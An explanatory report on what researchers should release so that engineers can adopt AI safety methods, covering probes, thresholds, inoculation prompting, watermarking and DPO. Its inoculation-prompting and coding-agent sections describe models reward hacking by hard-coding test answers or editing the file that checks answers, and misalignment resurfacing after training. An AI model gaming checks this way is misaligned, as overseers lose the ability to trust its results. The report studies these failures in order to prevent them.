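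Even a complete filter is useless on traffic that never reaches it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had the code, the weights and the people who invented the method, so better packaging in the usual sense would not have helped. A daily test prompt that the classifier should always flag might have helped, if someone had also sent it through those platforms.

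### What depends on the type of method

Any release needs the exact settings behind the published results, the version of the model that the researchers tested, an example input with its correct output, a cost figure with the baseline it is measured against, the known failures and a licence. All of this fits on a page or two. What else a release needs depends on the method.

A prompt is the easiest thing to release because its text is both the code and the artifact. The researchers still have to say whether it goes in the system message or the user's message, and which models they tried it on.

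To use a classifier that reads text, engineers need its weights, its prompt template, a threshold or verdict rule, and the code that interprets its answer. For a method that uses activations, they also need the layer, the token positions, and a way to access the activations inside a serving engine. For an evaluation, the most useful additions are a fixed version of the dataset, the scoring code, and the individual answers of a model that people will still be able to run next year.

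Changes to training are harder, because a good setting for one dataset may be a bad one for another. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 recent methods for preserving a model's refusals while a customer fine-tunes it. Over 60% of them were tested on a combination of datasets that no other method shared, so an engineer choosing among them can't compare most of the published results.

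The toolkit that Hossain and colleagues built shows that a common interface can require very little of each method. Each method provides one function, which takes a dataset and returns a fine-tuned model, along with a table of default settings for each dataset. A single default for the whole method would not reflect how much the training data can vary. The datasets range from 1,000 dialogue summaries to about 50,000 general instructions, and the toolkit can mix in harmful examples, at 5% or 30% in the demonstration.

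The release also has to define its safety measure. One measure in SafeTuneBed counts every reply without a refusal keyword as a successful attack. By that measure, a model fails if it answers a harmful request with nonsense or refuses without using one of the keywords.

### A complete release for one probe

The release below is invented, including its scores and error rates. It contains a harmful-prompt probe for an open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of width 4,096, the same shape as the engineer's Llama-3.1-8B.

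| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `promptprobe/` | Scoring code that installs with one command, the exact version of every dependency, a licence |
| `probe.safetensors` | 4,096 weights and one offset, about 16 KB |
| `config.json` | Model name and full commit ID of its weights; layer 17, counting from zero; user's text only, after the chat template; window of 10 tokens; threshold of 1.18 on the raw score |
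| `calibration.md` | Source, dates, languages and lengths of the 100,000 harmless prompts behind the threshold |
| `harmful.jsonl` | 500 harmful prompts for measuring detection |
| `tests.json` | Test inputs with expected scores |
| `calibrate.py` | Script that sets a new threshold from the user's own traffic |
| `README.md` | Cost, known failures, usage example |

Tsatsos's probe needed 12,289 numbers because it rescaled every activation first. The developer can fold that step into the weights before releasing them:

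*w · (x − μ) / σ + b = w′ · x + b′*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the lists of means and standard deviations. Each new weight is *w′ᵢ = wᵢ / σᵢ*, and the new offset is *b′ = b − Σ wᵢ · μᵢ / σᵢ*. The probe then has 4,097 parameters, which already include the rescaling, so engineers don't have to remember to do it separately when they install the probe.

The code pools the token scores by taking the highest ten-token average, or the average of all the scores if the prompt has fewer than ten tokens. It leaves out the attention weights that Kramár and colleagues added to this older method, so the pooling step has no parameters to train.

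The words "on the raw score" in the configuration file prevent another silent fault. Kramár and colleagues first convert the score to a number between 0 and 1,

*p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)*

and compare *p* with the threshold. A raw score of 1.18 becomes 0.765. If an engineer made the same conversion here but kept the threshold of 1.18, her filter would never block anything, because *p* can't exceed 1.

The probe takes roughly 8,000 operations per token: 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The model takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token. The probe therefore adds about one part in two million to the model's computation if the server already provides the activations. A second copy of the model would have to process every prompt through 18 of its 32 layers, adding about 56% to the computation for reading prompts. The release's line on computation should give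 both figures. A real release would also report the added delay, measured on a named GPU and serving engine.

The test inputs should cover the faults that produce no error message:

| Test input | Expected score | Likely fault if the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | −2.9 | Wrong layer, template or model version |
| "How can I kill a person?" | 4.1 | The same |
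| Both questions at once, from two users | −2.9 and 4.1 | The hook mixes rows from different requests |
| The harmful question inside 20,000 tokens of program code | 3.6 | The code averages over the whole prompt, or loses a piece of it |
| The same long prompt again | 3.6 | The engine reused cached text, so the probe never saw it |

A tolerance of ±0.1 would allow for rounding differences between machines. A developer can make this file in an afternoon by running the reference implementation on the inputs and saving the scores.

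The usage example is then short:

```python
from promptprobe import Probe

probe = Probe("harmful-prompts-8b", server=my_server)
probe.self_test()        # stops if a test score is off by more than 0.1
probe.calibrate("recent_prompts.jsonl", flag_rate=0.001)

result = probe.check("How can I kill a Python process?")
print(result.score, result.flagged)      # -2.9 False
```

Under known failures, the developer should state that the probe reads only prompts, list the languages in the training data, and warn that any fine-tune of the model requires new tests. The developer should also report the miss rate for harmful requests hidden in stories, since requests rewritten this way often got past the Gemini probe.

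The release doesn't include the training code or training prompts. The engineer can run the probe without them, but she would need them to train a new one when her company changes models, so they are the first things to add. Publishing the probe's weights lets attackers test prompts in private, but this matters less than it would for Claude, because anyone who has an open-weight model can train a similar probe. Private testing is still a reason to combine the public probe with a second check.

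### Why the threshold needs a script

Suppose the engineer's company grows until it receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%, the probe raises

999,900 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.9 ≈ 1,000 + 90 = 1,090

alarms a day, of which 90 are right. That is about one in twelve. If a person spends 30 seconds on each alarm, checking them takes nine hours. The company could instead send them all to a guard model, which would then read only about 0.1% of the traffic.

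All of this depends on the 0.1%, which the developer measured on the calibration prompts. If the scores of those prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold of 1.18 is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.1% of harmless prompts exceed it. Another company's harmless prompts might score higher on average, perhaps because its customers write about security or medicine. The next table shows the effect of a small shift in that average. The last column assumes that the company resets the threshold to get back to 0.1%, and that harmful prompts score the same as before.

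| Average harmless score | False positive rate at 1.18 | False alarms a day | Detection after resetting to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.017% | 165 | 96% |
| −5 (as calibrated) | 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
| −4 | 0.48% | 4,800 | 78% |
| −3 | 1.8% | 18,300 | 61% |

A shift of one point, half a standard deviation, nearly quintuples the false alarms. Checking them by hand would take about 41 hours a day. In the first row, the default threshold is too high, so the company gets few alarms and would have no reason to suspect that a lower threshold could catch more attacks. Real scores rarely follow a normal curve so far from the mean, so the true errors could be larger or smaller. The company can find out only by measuring them on its own prompts.

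A simple script can set the threshold by scoring 100,000 recent prompts and taking the hundredth-highest score. The prompts don't need labels, because only about ten of them will be harmful, too few to move the threshold much. A sample of 10,000 is too small, because only about ten scores would lie above the threshold and the real rate of flagged prompts could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

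A company with 1,000 prompts a day would need more than three months to collect that many prompts. It should probably accept a false positive rate of 1%, which means only ten false alarms a day. It can set a threshold for that rate with the same relative precision from 10,000 prompts. The best threshold therefore depends on both the volume and the content of the company's traffic, which the developer doesn't know.

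The engineer can't measure the detection rate on her own traffic, because it contains too few harmful prompts and she doesn't know which they are. The release therefore includes 500 harmful prompts. After choosing the threshold, the script tests it on these prompts and prints the share caught, which is accurate to within about three percentage points for prompts of that kind. Her own attackers may write differently, so the result is more useful for comparing thresholds than for predicting the share of their prompts that will be caught.

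The default of 1.18 is still useful on the first day. But engineers may never change it, as PSI's users kept to the recommended privacy settings. To guard against this, the package could log its verdicts but block nothing until someone runs the script.

### Good packaging for a method with strong rivals

Sparse autoencoders are a useful test of the case for packaging because they had so much of it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations *h* as a sum of directions from a long list:

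*h ≈ b + f₁ · d₁ + f₂ · d₂ + … + fₘ · dₘ*

Training pushes most strengths *f* to zero for each token. The few directions that remain, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a particular city.

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. An engineer could get started within minutes, because the open-source library SAELens loads and trains autoencoders and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone browse their features with example texts and short labels.

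Simple alternatives then beat sparse autoencoders on several practical tasks. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering Gemma 2 and of detecting concepts in text. Ordinary prompting was best for steering, simple methods such as taking the difference between average activations were best for detection, and autoencoders weren't competitive on either task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025). An ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent in prompts better than probes built on autoencoder features, especially on prompts unlike the training data. Their team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

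A 16-kilobyte file would have been the better tool for the engineer's purpose. Convenient packaging can't make up for a weaker method, and it may lead people to choose one. In this case it also helped expose the weakness, because Wu and colleagues could run their comparison on Gemma Scope's autoencoders without training their own.

Later results are more favourable. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, point out that people usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but such a feature may have little effect on what the model writes. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that need labelled data. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from a lack of guidance about which feature to choose.

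Autoencoders also seem better suited to finding things that nobody has thought to look for, as Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), because unlike probes they don't need labelled examples of what to detect. In an Anthropic exercise described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams identified the hidden objective of a deliberately mistrained model, using autoencoders among other tools. A release that stated which tasks autoencoders performed better or worse on than other methods would have saved many engineers from trying them on the wrong tasks.

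### A method that fitted in one sentence

Inoculation prompting, by contrast, spread with almost no packaging. It addresses training data that teaches a model something useful and something bad at once. For example, a model that learns to program from automatically graded exercises may also learn reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It might write code that returns the expected answers to the tests but fails on every other input.

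In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". After training, people use the model without the instruction. Their explanation is that a model which already cheats when told to learns nothing from examples of cheating under that instruction, so training doesn't make it cheat without the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues developed the method at the same time and proposed its name, in a paper with the same main title.

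Wichers and colleagues released code, but an engineer with a working training set-up hardly needs it, because what she has to add is a one-sentence instruction. They suggest trying several candidate instructions on the model before training and picking the one that produces the most bad behaviour. The correlation between how much bad behaviour an instruction produces and how well it works in training is noisy, and it broke down for one model that was poor at following instructions, but the test requires no fine-tuning.

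At least one other group has used the method in this way. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that could cheat at arithmetic puzzles by changing the file that checks the answers. The researchers copied one sentence from Wichers and colleagues' work and appended it to the training prompts of two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the sentence.

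Anthropic's own reports show that it uses the method to train its Claude models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists inoculation prompting among its measures against reward hacking in Claude Opus 4.6 and says that it applied the method "in our highest-risk settings". In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, it describes the method as a backup to checks on the training tasks and monitoring of the training data. The reports don't give the wording of the instructions or the share of training that used them. They also don't measure how much the method helped, so they are weak evidence of its benefit.

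Anthropic was also unusually well placed to adopt the method. Two of Wichers's co-authors work there, and the research came out of its fellowship programme. Anthropic's quick adoption doesn't show that a company with no link to the inventors would have managed as easily, although *Countdown-Code* suggests that it could.

Adding the sentence also affected Anthropic's other safety checks. When the company tested its training monitor on known examples of reward hacking, the monitor caught about 90% of them. Anthropic says it missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permissible. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 rated every training task for signs that it might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18 out of 100, but the highest scores went to maths problems with an inoculation prompt. The release should therefore include a one-line compatibility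 note saying that engineers who add such prompts should tell whoever maintains the monitoring.

Wichers and colleagues list other limits that belong in the instructions. The engineer has to know in advance which behaviour to prevent. Training for more passes over the data sometimes weakened the effect, and in some cases the trained model complied more readily with harmful requests. They tested only training on fixed examples, but much of the reward hacking that worries companies arises in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own attempts. A study cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) found only partial protection in that setting. Even so, one of the researchers behind *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) expects laboratories to need the method as well as better checks on training tasks, because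 some reward hacking will get past the checks.

The most serious limit is that the bad behaviour can come back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code, with an instruction on every example to be a malicious, evil assistant. Without this inoculation, training on such code can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. The inoculated models still gave misaligned answers under some other system prompts, including benign ones. An engineer who tests her model only with an empty system prompt could miss this, so she should test it with the prompts her product uses.

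Users can also bring the behaviour back on purpose, because the training instruction is in plain English. Africa and Holmes trained three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on data such as reckless sports advice, using an improved form of inoculation prompting that mixes in clean examples. When they then typed the training instruction, or something close to it, and asked unrelated questions, 12% to 32% of the answers were misaligned in the settings where the test was informative.

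More elaborate methods don't always do better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier and larger stage of training. On risky advice, this cut the rate of misaligned answers from 0.49 to 0.21. Plain inoculation prompting did better on the kind of advice in the training data and about as well on other subjects.

Africa and Holmes propose a smaller solution, which replaces the English instruction with a new token that no user can type. They use about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers to teach the unchanged model what the token means. The engineer then uses the token as the instruction during fine-tuning and deletes it before deployment. With this method, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost part of the behaviour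 that the researchers wanted to keep. An attacker with access to the weights could also recover some of the bad behaviour in two of the models.

The new token is two lists of numbers, about 20 kilobytes in total. An engineer who adopts this version needs those lists or a way to train her own, the exact model they belong to, and a test to check that the token is gone from the deployed model.

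## Who should do the packaging

Packaging a method involves several jobs that suit different people. Researchers can write down their settings and save a few test scores in a day or two. A plug-in for a serving engine takes weeks to build, and someone then has to repair it whenever the engine changes. When the paper comes out, researchers should publish the numbers that only they have. Integrators, who fit a method into a particular product or serving system, should connect it to their own software. An outside group should take over the shared code once several companies depend on it.

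There are good reasons for researchers to do all the packaging. They know the settings missing from their papers, such as the smoothing value in Anthropic's live probe, and one careful release saves every adopter from repeating the work. But researchers get most of their credit for papers, and few of them run a server with thousands of users. Most methods will also never be adopted, because no company will install more than a handful of them.

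Integrators know their own software and traffic, and they work only on methods that somebody wants. However, they can't recover an unpublished setting from the paper, and companies that work separately will each have to solve the same problem.

Third parties can maintain tools that neither researchers nor engineers are paid to maintain, as the UK AI Security Institute did with vLLM-Lens and Mozilla.ai did with its common interface for guard models. But they struggle to get steady funding, as the maintainers of Inspect Evals found. Volunteers can help with the first repair. BlueDot suggests that they set aside 20 to 40 hours for a project and finish within a week, partly because a completed project helps them get a job in the field. This gives volunteers a good reason to fix a repository once, but not to return the next year when a dependency changes.

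### When packaging pays

Packaging saves more work than it costs if

*p · N · s > B + U*

where *p* is the chance that anyone adopts the method, *N* the number of adopters if so, *s* the weeks that each of them saves, *B* the weeks of building and *U* the weeks of upkeep. The two examples below use invented numbers.

| | Probe for a popular open-weight model | vLLM plug-in for a new steering method |
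|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 30% | 5% |
| Adopters, if any | 20 | 10 |
| Weeks saved by each | 2 | 4 |
| Expected saving | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Building | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Upkeep | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Worth doing? | Yes, 12 against 5 | No, 2 against 14 |

The chance of adoption matters most and is the hardest number to guess. The plug-in would break even at a 14 / (10 × 4), or 35%, chance of adoption, and hardly any new method has a chance that high when its paper appears.

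The steering method is too unpromising to justify a plug-in, but a page of numbers would still be worth releasing. Suppose its inventors spend one day, or 0.2 weeks, writing down the layers, the strength and a few expected outputs, and this saves each adopter a week of guessing. The expected saving is 5% × 10 × 1, or 0.5 weeks, which is more than twice the time spent.

The answer also changes with time. If one company adopts the steering method and the other nine are likely to follow, a shared plug-in that takes 14 weeks to build would save those nine companies 36 weeks. It makes sense to wait for that first adopter before building the plug-in. But waiting to record the settings is a bad idea, because the student who chose them may have left by then, and nobody else will remember why they chose layer 17.

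This calculation counts only working time, so it omits the harm done when a filter silently fails, unless someone adds that harm to *s*. It also pools everyone's weeks together. In the first example the inventors spend five weeks and other people save 12 on average, so the work is worthwhile overall but not for the inventors. A funder who wants the probe in use should probably pay for those five weeks as part of the research grant.

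### Pressure and inconvenience

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has long treated ease of use as part of its job. Buck Shlegeris, then its chief technology officer, offered a simple model of adoption in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Buck, 2021). In his model, a laboratory uses a safety method if the pressure to do so is greater than the inconvenience. The pressure can come from its leaders, employees, investors, customers or regulators.

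Buck's examples of inconvenience go well beyond installation. A method might need an unfamiliar programming language that lacks the usual machine learning libraries. It might complicate the training process, or depend on an independent red team whose warnings the company takes seriously. It might also require work that the laboratory is bad at. He had the impression that machine learning researchers dislike dealing with human labellers and so underuse methods that need them.

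He distinguishes three reasons a good method could go unused. The laboratory may not care, it may care somewhat but find the method too inconvenient, or the method may make its models uncompetitive. Packaging mainly helps in the second case. A laboratory that feels no pressure won't install even a one-line filter, and an example script can't make up for a method that makes the model much worse.

Buck also guessed that perhaps 30% of the risk from AI accidents came from cases where researchers had more or less solved the problem in time but laboratories didn't use the solution. This was a quick answer on a forum, and he gave no data for it. If the true figure is even 10%, making methods easier to adopt deserves far more effort than most research groups give it.

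Redwood planned to make methods easier to adopt instead of putting more pressure on laboratories to adopt them. It would try methods on a small scale and fix the practical problems, and laboratories could then get help from people who had already made the method work. Buck suggested repeating this every year on the most capable systems available, like a fire drill, so that a laboratory could hire people with recent practice when it needed them. Their help may be more useful than any package to a frontier laboratory, which probably can't use an outsider's plug-in. Small companies still need the packaged files because they can't hire the inventors.

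Pressure and inconvenience also affect each other, which the model leaves out. A regulator can more easily require a filter that adds 1% to running costs than one that adds 24%. Customers can ask for a safeguard by name once a competitor has it.

### Safety tools as products

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn argues that companies should build some of these tools for profit. He compares safety to solar power, where the work moved from universities to companies as progress came to depend on large-scale manufacturing rather than scientific discoveries. He thinks customer feedback is now at least as useful as traditional research in some areas of AI safety. His best example is monitoring AI agents. Many businesses will want to know what their agents are doing, and a good method for catching one kind of failure can often be adapted to catch others.

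Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which is building tools to monitor and control coding agents, so he would gain if readers agreed with him. He is open about this work and names the main dangers: many parts of safety would not benefit from having to make a profit, and a company can drift away from the serious problem toward whatever currently sells.

His argument is strong on upkeep. Customers who pay every month give a company a reason to repair its software after each vLLM release, a reason that grants and volunteers rarely provide. His argument is weaker on quality, because customers complain about false alarms, delays and crashes but not about missed attacks. A market would probably have rewarded Diffprivlib, the privacy library that people liked best but used incorrectly. A company that sells a safety filter should therefore publish test inputs with expected scores, as researchers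 should, and let someone who isn't selling the filter measure how many attacks it misses.

Hobbhahn lists Inspect, which a government institute built, among the tools that a company could have built. A commercial version would not obviously have been better. Part of Inspect's value is that competing laboratories and governments can all read the code and run the same tests, and a company might have had good reasons to charge for access or keep some of the code private.

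### SynthID-Text: one method, two implementations

Google released its text watermark in two versions, one for researchers and one for products, so readers can see what changed between them.

SynthID-Text leaves a statistical signal in a model's writing that a detector can find later. In the simplest form of the method, the software draws two candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities. A function called *g*, which depends on secret keys and on the last few tokens, gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher value wins, and the software breaks ties at random. Anyone with the keys can recompute these values for a finished text and average them. In ordinary text the average is about 0.5. In watermarked text it is about

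*0.5 + (1 − c) / 4*

where *c* is the chance that both candidates are the same token. If *c* is 0.2, the average rises to 0.7. Over 200 tokens, chance typically moves the average by only 0.035, so the signal is easy to see. If the question has one correct answer and *c* is 0.9, the average is 0.525 and the signal disappears in the noise. This is why Google warns that the watermark works less well on factual replies. The released software repeats the contest in several layers, one for each key.

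Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* is the reference implementation and states that it is not for production use. Google's *SynthID* calls the version in Hugging Face's Transformers library "production-grade" and recommends the reference code to anyone bringing the method to other frameworks.

| | Reference code | Transformers version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reproducing the paper, guiding new ports | Use in products |
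| Models | Gemma and GPT-2 | Any language model that uses the library's text generation function |
| Keys | Fixed in the code | The user must supply them |
| Detector without training | Yes, a simple average | Not part of the published instructions |
| Trained detector | One for each set of keys | One for each set of keys, from at least 10,000 examples |

The fixed keys are the clearest reason to keep the reference code out of a product. Everyone who used the code would produce the same watermark, and anyone could read the keys and put the watermark on human-written text. Different default keys would not help, because a default key is not secret. The Transformers version requires users to enter keys, much as OpenDP requires them to enter a range.

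Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends 20 to 30 random integers as keys. It gives a default of 5 for the other required setting, the length of the token sequences that *g* depends on, and explains that longer sequences make the watermark easier to detect but easier to break by editing. This is good documentation, but the worked example in Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* undermines part of it by using nine keys, fewer than half the recommended minimum, and printing them on a public page. Some engineers will surely copy these keys, as PSI's users copied its recommended settings. The example could generate fresh keys instead without being any longer.

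Detection takes much more work than watermarking. An engineer can add the watermark by passing one extra argument, but to detect it she has to generate watermarked and ordinary text with her own model, train a classifier, and choose two thresholds to separate "watermarked", "uncertain" and "not watermarked". She also has to decide whether outsiders may use the detector. Hugging Face's *SynthID Text* (2024), the guide to the training script, recommends training and running the detector on the same type of hardware, because the method's random numbers depend on it. A team that trained on a GPU and later moved detection to cheaper ordinary processors could get unreliable scores without an error message.

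Sumedh Ghaisas of Google and Joao Gante of Hugging Face shared the work of moving the method into Transformers. Ghaisas began submitting code in August 2024. Gante reworked it and opened the final request, gante (2024), *Add SynthID (watermerking by Google DeepMind)*, which was accepted on 23 October, about nine weeks after the first contribution. The reviewer, another maintainer of the library, wrote that he had "no idea what tpr and fpr means", so Gante expanded the explanation in the code. The abbreviations stand for true and false positive rate, which any researcher in the field would recognise, so Google's researchers would probably never have noticed the problem. A new user might have been too embarrassed to ask.

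Hugging Face also took on the upkeep. Version 5.9.0 of Transformers still includes the watermark, even after the library's move from version 4 to version 5. Google left other frameworks to volunteers, and *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* invites the open-source community to extend the method. An engineer who serves her model with vLLM can't reuse the Transformers code as is, because that code works through Transformers' own generation function. As vLLM's *Logits Processors* explains, the engine applies steps like watermarking to a whole batch of requests at once, so a port has to track each request's recent tokens separately.

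### Direct preference optimisation: a port without the inventors

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needed less cooperation. It trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. A developer can use it for safety by pairing a refusal with a harmful answer and marking the refusal as preferred. For a prompt *x* with preferred reply *y₁* and rejected reply *y₂*, the loss is

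*L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])*

where *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, *π₀* the probability that the original model gave to it, and *σ* the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The setting *β* controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred reply by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the bracket is 10. With *β* at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31.

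Researchers at Stanford published DPO at the end of May 2023. Kashif Rasul, an engineer at Hugging Face, added it to TRL, the company's library for this kind of training, and the early August release included it. That took about two months, about as long as SynthID-Text took, but the Stanford researchers did not have to write the port.

The method was unusually easy to port. The paper gave the formula, a few lines of code for the loss and the value of *β*. Training libraries already compute the probability of a reply, and the loss needs only four of these probabilities for each pair of replies. Nobody has to release a trained file, set a threshold or modify a serving engine. Engineers can check a port by hand because the loss at the first step must be 0.69 for any model and any data.

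Demand helped at least as much. DPO replaced a more complicated procedure that companies were already using to make chat models helpful, so library maintainers had a commercial reason to add it quickly. A method that only reduces harm would have attracted fewer volunteers. SynthID-Text and DPO are both famous successes with a large company behind the port, so we can't tell from them what happens to an ordinary paper that no maintainer has heard of. They do suggest that an integrator can do the rest of the work alone when a formula and one number describe the method completely, as with DPO. SynthID-Text's inventors had to help because it had secret keys, a detector and hardware-dependent behaviour.

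### What developers say they lack

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build software on models that someone else trained. They held hour-long interviews with 16 developers, surveyed 86 more, and examined 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

Developers in the survey rated how far they agreed that each of 11 problems made safety work difficult, on a scale from 1 to 5. Poor documentation and a lack of staff scored highest, at 4.26 each. Other problems included a gap in developers' technical knowledge (4.21), a lack of systems for monitoring deployed software (4.20) and a shortage of money and time (4.00). The trade-off between safety and performance scored lowest, at 3.72.

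This order fits the argument for packaging quite well, since better instructions would directly help with the documentation problem and partly make up for missing staff and knowledge. But the ranking is uncertain, because respondents agreed with nearly everything on the list. Ten of the 11 scores lie between 4.00 and 4.26, and with 86 people a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance. Only four of the 16 interviewees had raised poor documentation before the researchers put it in the survey. The complaint was also about the documentation of models and datasets, especially missing records of safety tests. Developers would probably say the same about safety methods, but the researchers didn't ask.

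The interviewees' actions are more informative than the scores. Fourteen of the 16 tested their model's safety in some way, though for some this meant choosing a few questions at random and reading the answers. Seven filtered the model's inputs or outputs, and one of them mentioned Llama Guard. Only five looked into the model's safety before choosing it, and only three examined the data. Eight said they relied to some extent on model suppliers to follow good safety practice.

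A developer who tests a model with a few random questions needs a ready-made set of test prompts and a command that runs them more than a better method. Another interviewee said his company forbade "untrusted" third-party libraries without defining the word, so his team sometimes had to decide for itself. A small research repository with one author and no licence would count as untrusted under almost any definition, while a feature inside Transformers would usually be allowed. Library maintainers who add a method therefore also make it easier for engineers to get permission to use it, which researchers can't easily do on their own.

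Half of the cases in the incident reports involved unreliable models, and 31% involved people using software irresponsibly or for purposes it wasn't designed for. Packaging can do little to prevent that kind of misuse, such as a manager letting a program decide whom to dismiss.

The evidence has limits beyond the small numbers. The researchers wrote to 667 people through Hugging Face and got 13 interviews, then added five people from their own network and discarded two interviews. They did not check developers' descriptions of their own habits. Nearly half of the survey respondents had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, and few worked on systems whose failure could kill someone. The results are a fair picture of ordinary product teams in early 2025, but not of frontier laboratories or hospitals.

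Gao and colleagues recommend better documentation from model developers and a practical safety checklist from policymakers. The first recommendation also applies in part to the developers who responded to the survey. Depending on the safety problem, between 24% and 34% of them gave low priority to documenting their own software, so anyone who builds on their work will have the same complaint about poor documentation.

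### Coding agents as integrators

The question of who should do the packaging may seem out of date if a coding agent can install a repository, write the missing plug-in and repair it after each update.

Agents have become good at running other people's research code. CORE-Bench, from researchers at Princeton, gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper, and the agent has to install everything, run it and answer questions about the results. In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 the researchers declared the benchmark solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their own agent software and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the latter score rose to 95% after they corrected grading errors by hand. However, people had already confirmed that the code for these papers would run, so the typical research repository is harder. The jump from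 78% to 95% also shows the risk of relying on automatic checks, because a person had to read the answers to find the grader's errors.

Adapting a method to new software is a different task from running it. The vLLM-Lens developers found that coding agents could add new hooks to their plug-in fairly easily but struggled to reason about the internals of vLLM, which has little documentation for its plug-in system. An agent can add a hook by copying a working example a few lines away, but it has to understand how distant parts of the engine work together to know which rows of a batch belong to which user, or that only one of several GPUs should save the activations. The developers responded by publishing a short explanation of where their code connects to vLLM, which helps both people and agents. Agents have improved quickly, so this weakness may not last.

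When agents make integration easier, a shared plug-in can become harder to justify, because each company can more easily build its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents reduce the work of building the steering plug-in from six weeks to two and its upkeep from eight weeks to four. They also help companies that work alone, so a shared plug-in now saves each adopter one week instead of four. The chance of adoption needed to break even becomes (2 + 4) / (10 × 1), or 60%, up from 35%.

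The page of settings and expected scores doesn't lose its value in the same way. An agent can try every layer of a model, but it needs a correct score to compare with before it can tell which layer the researchers used. With that score, it can find the right layer in minutes. Agents therefore strengthen the case for researchers to publish their numbers rather than write plug-ins.

Silent faults are harder to find and fix when each company has its own plug-in. Suppose each plug-in has a 10% chance of containing one. Ten companies will have one faulty filter between them on average, whether they use separate plug-ins or share one, since a shared plug-in has a 10% chance of making all ten filters faulty. But ten teams using the same code are more likely to notice the fault, and one repair fixes it for all of them. A company that relies on its agent's private plug-in has to find the fault by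 itself.

An agent can fix crashes on its own, because it can keep working until the error message disappears. A silent fault produces no error message, so the agent will stop and report success. People therefore have to supply a test that reveals such faults. If the same agent writes the plug-in and the test, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. The test's expected scores should come from the inventors' own run, and the agent should not be able to edit the file that contains them. The models in *Countdown-Code* learned to cheat by changing such a file.

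For the engineer with the Llama probe, this leaves perhaps a day of work. She runs the release's test inputs through every route into her product and reads a sample of the flagged prompts herself. An agent can calculate how many harmless users each threshold would block and how many attacks it would miss, but someone at her company has to choose the threshold, because that means deciding how many wrongly blocked customers the company should accept to stop one more attack.
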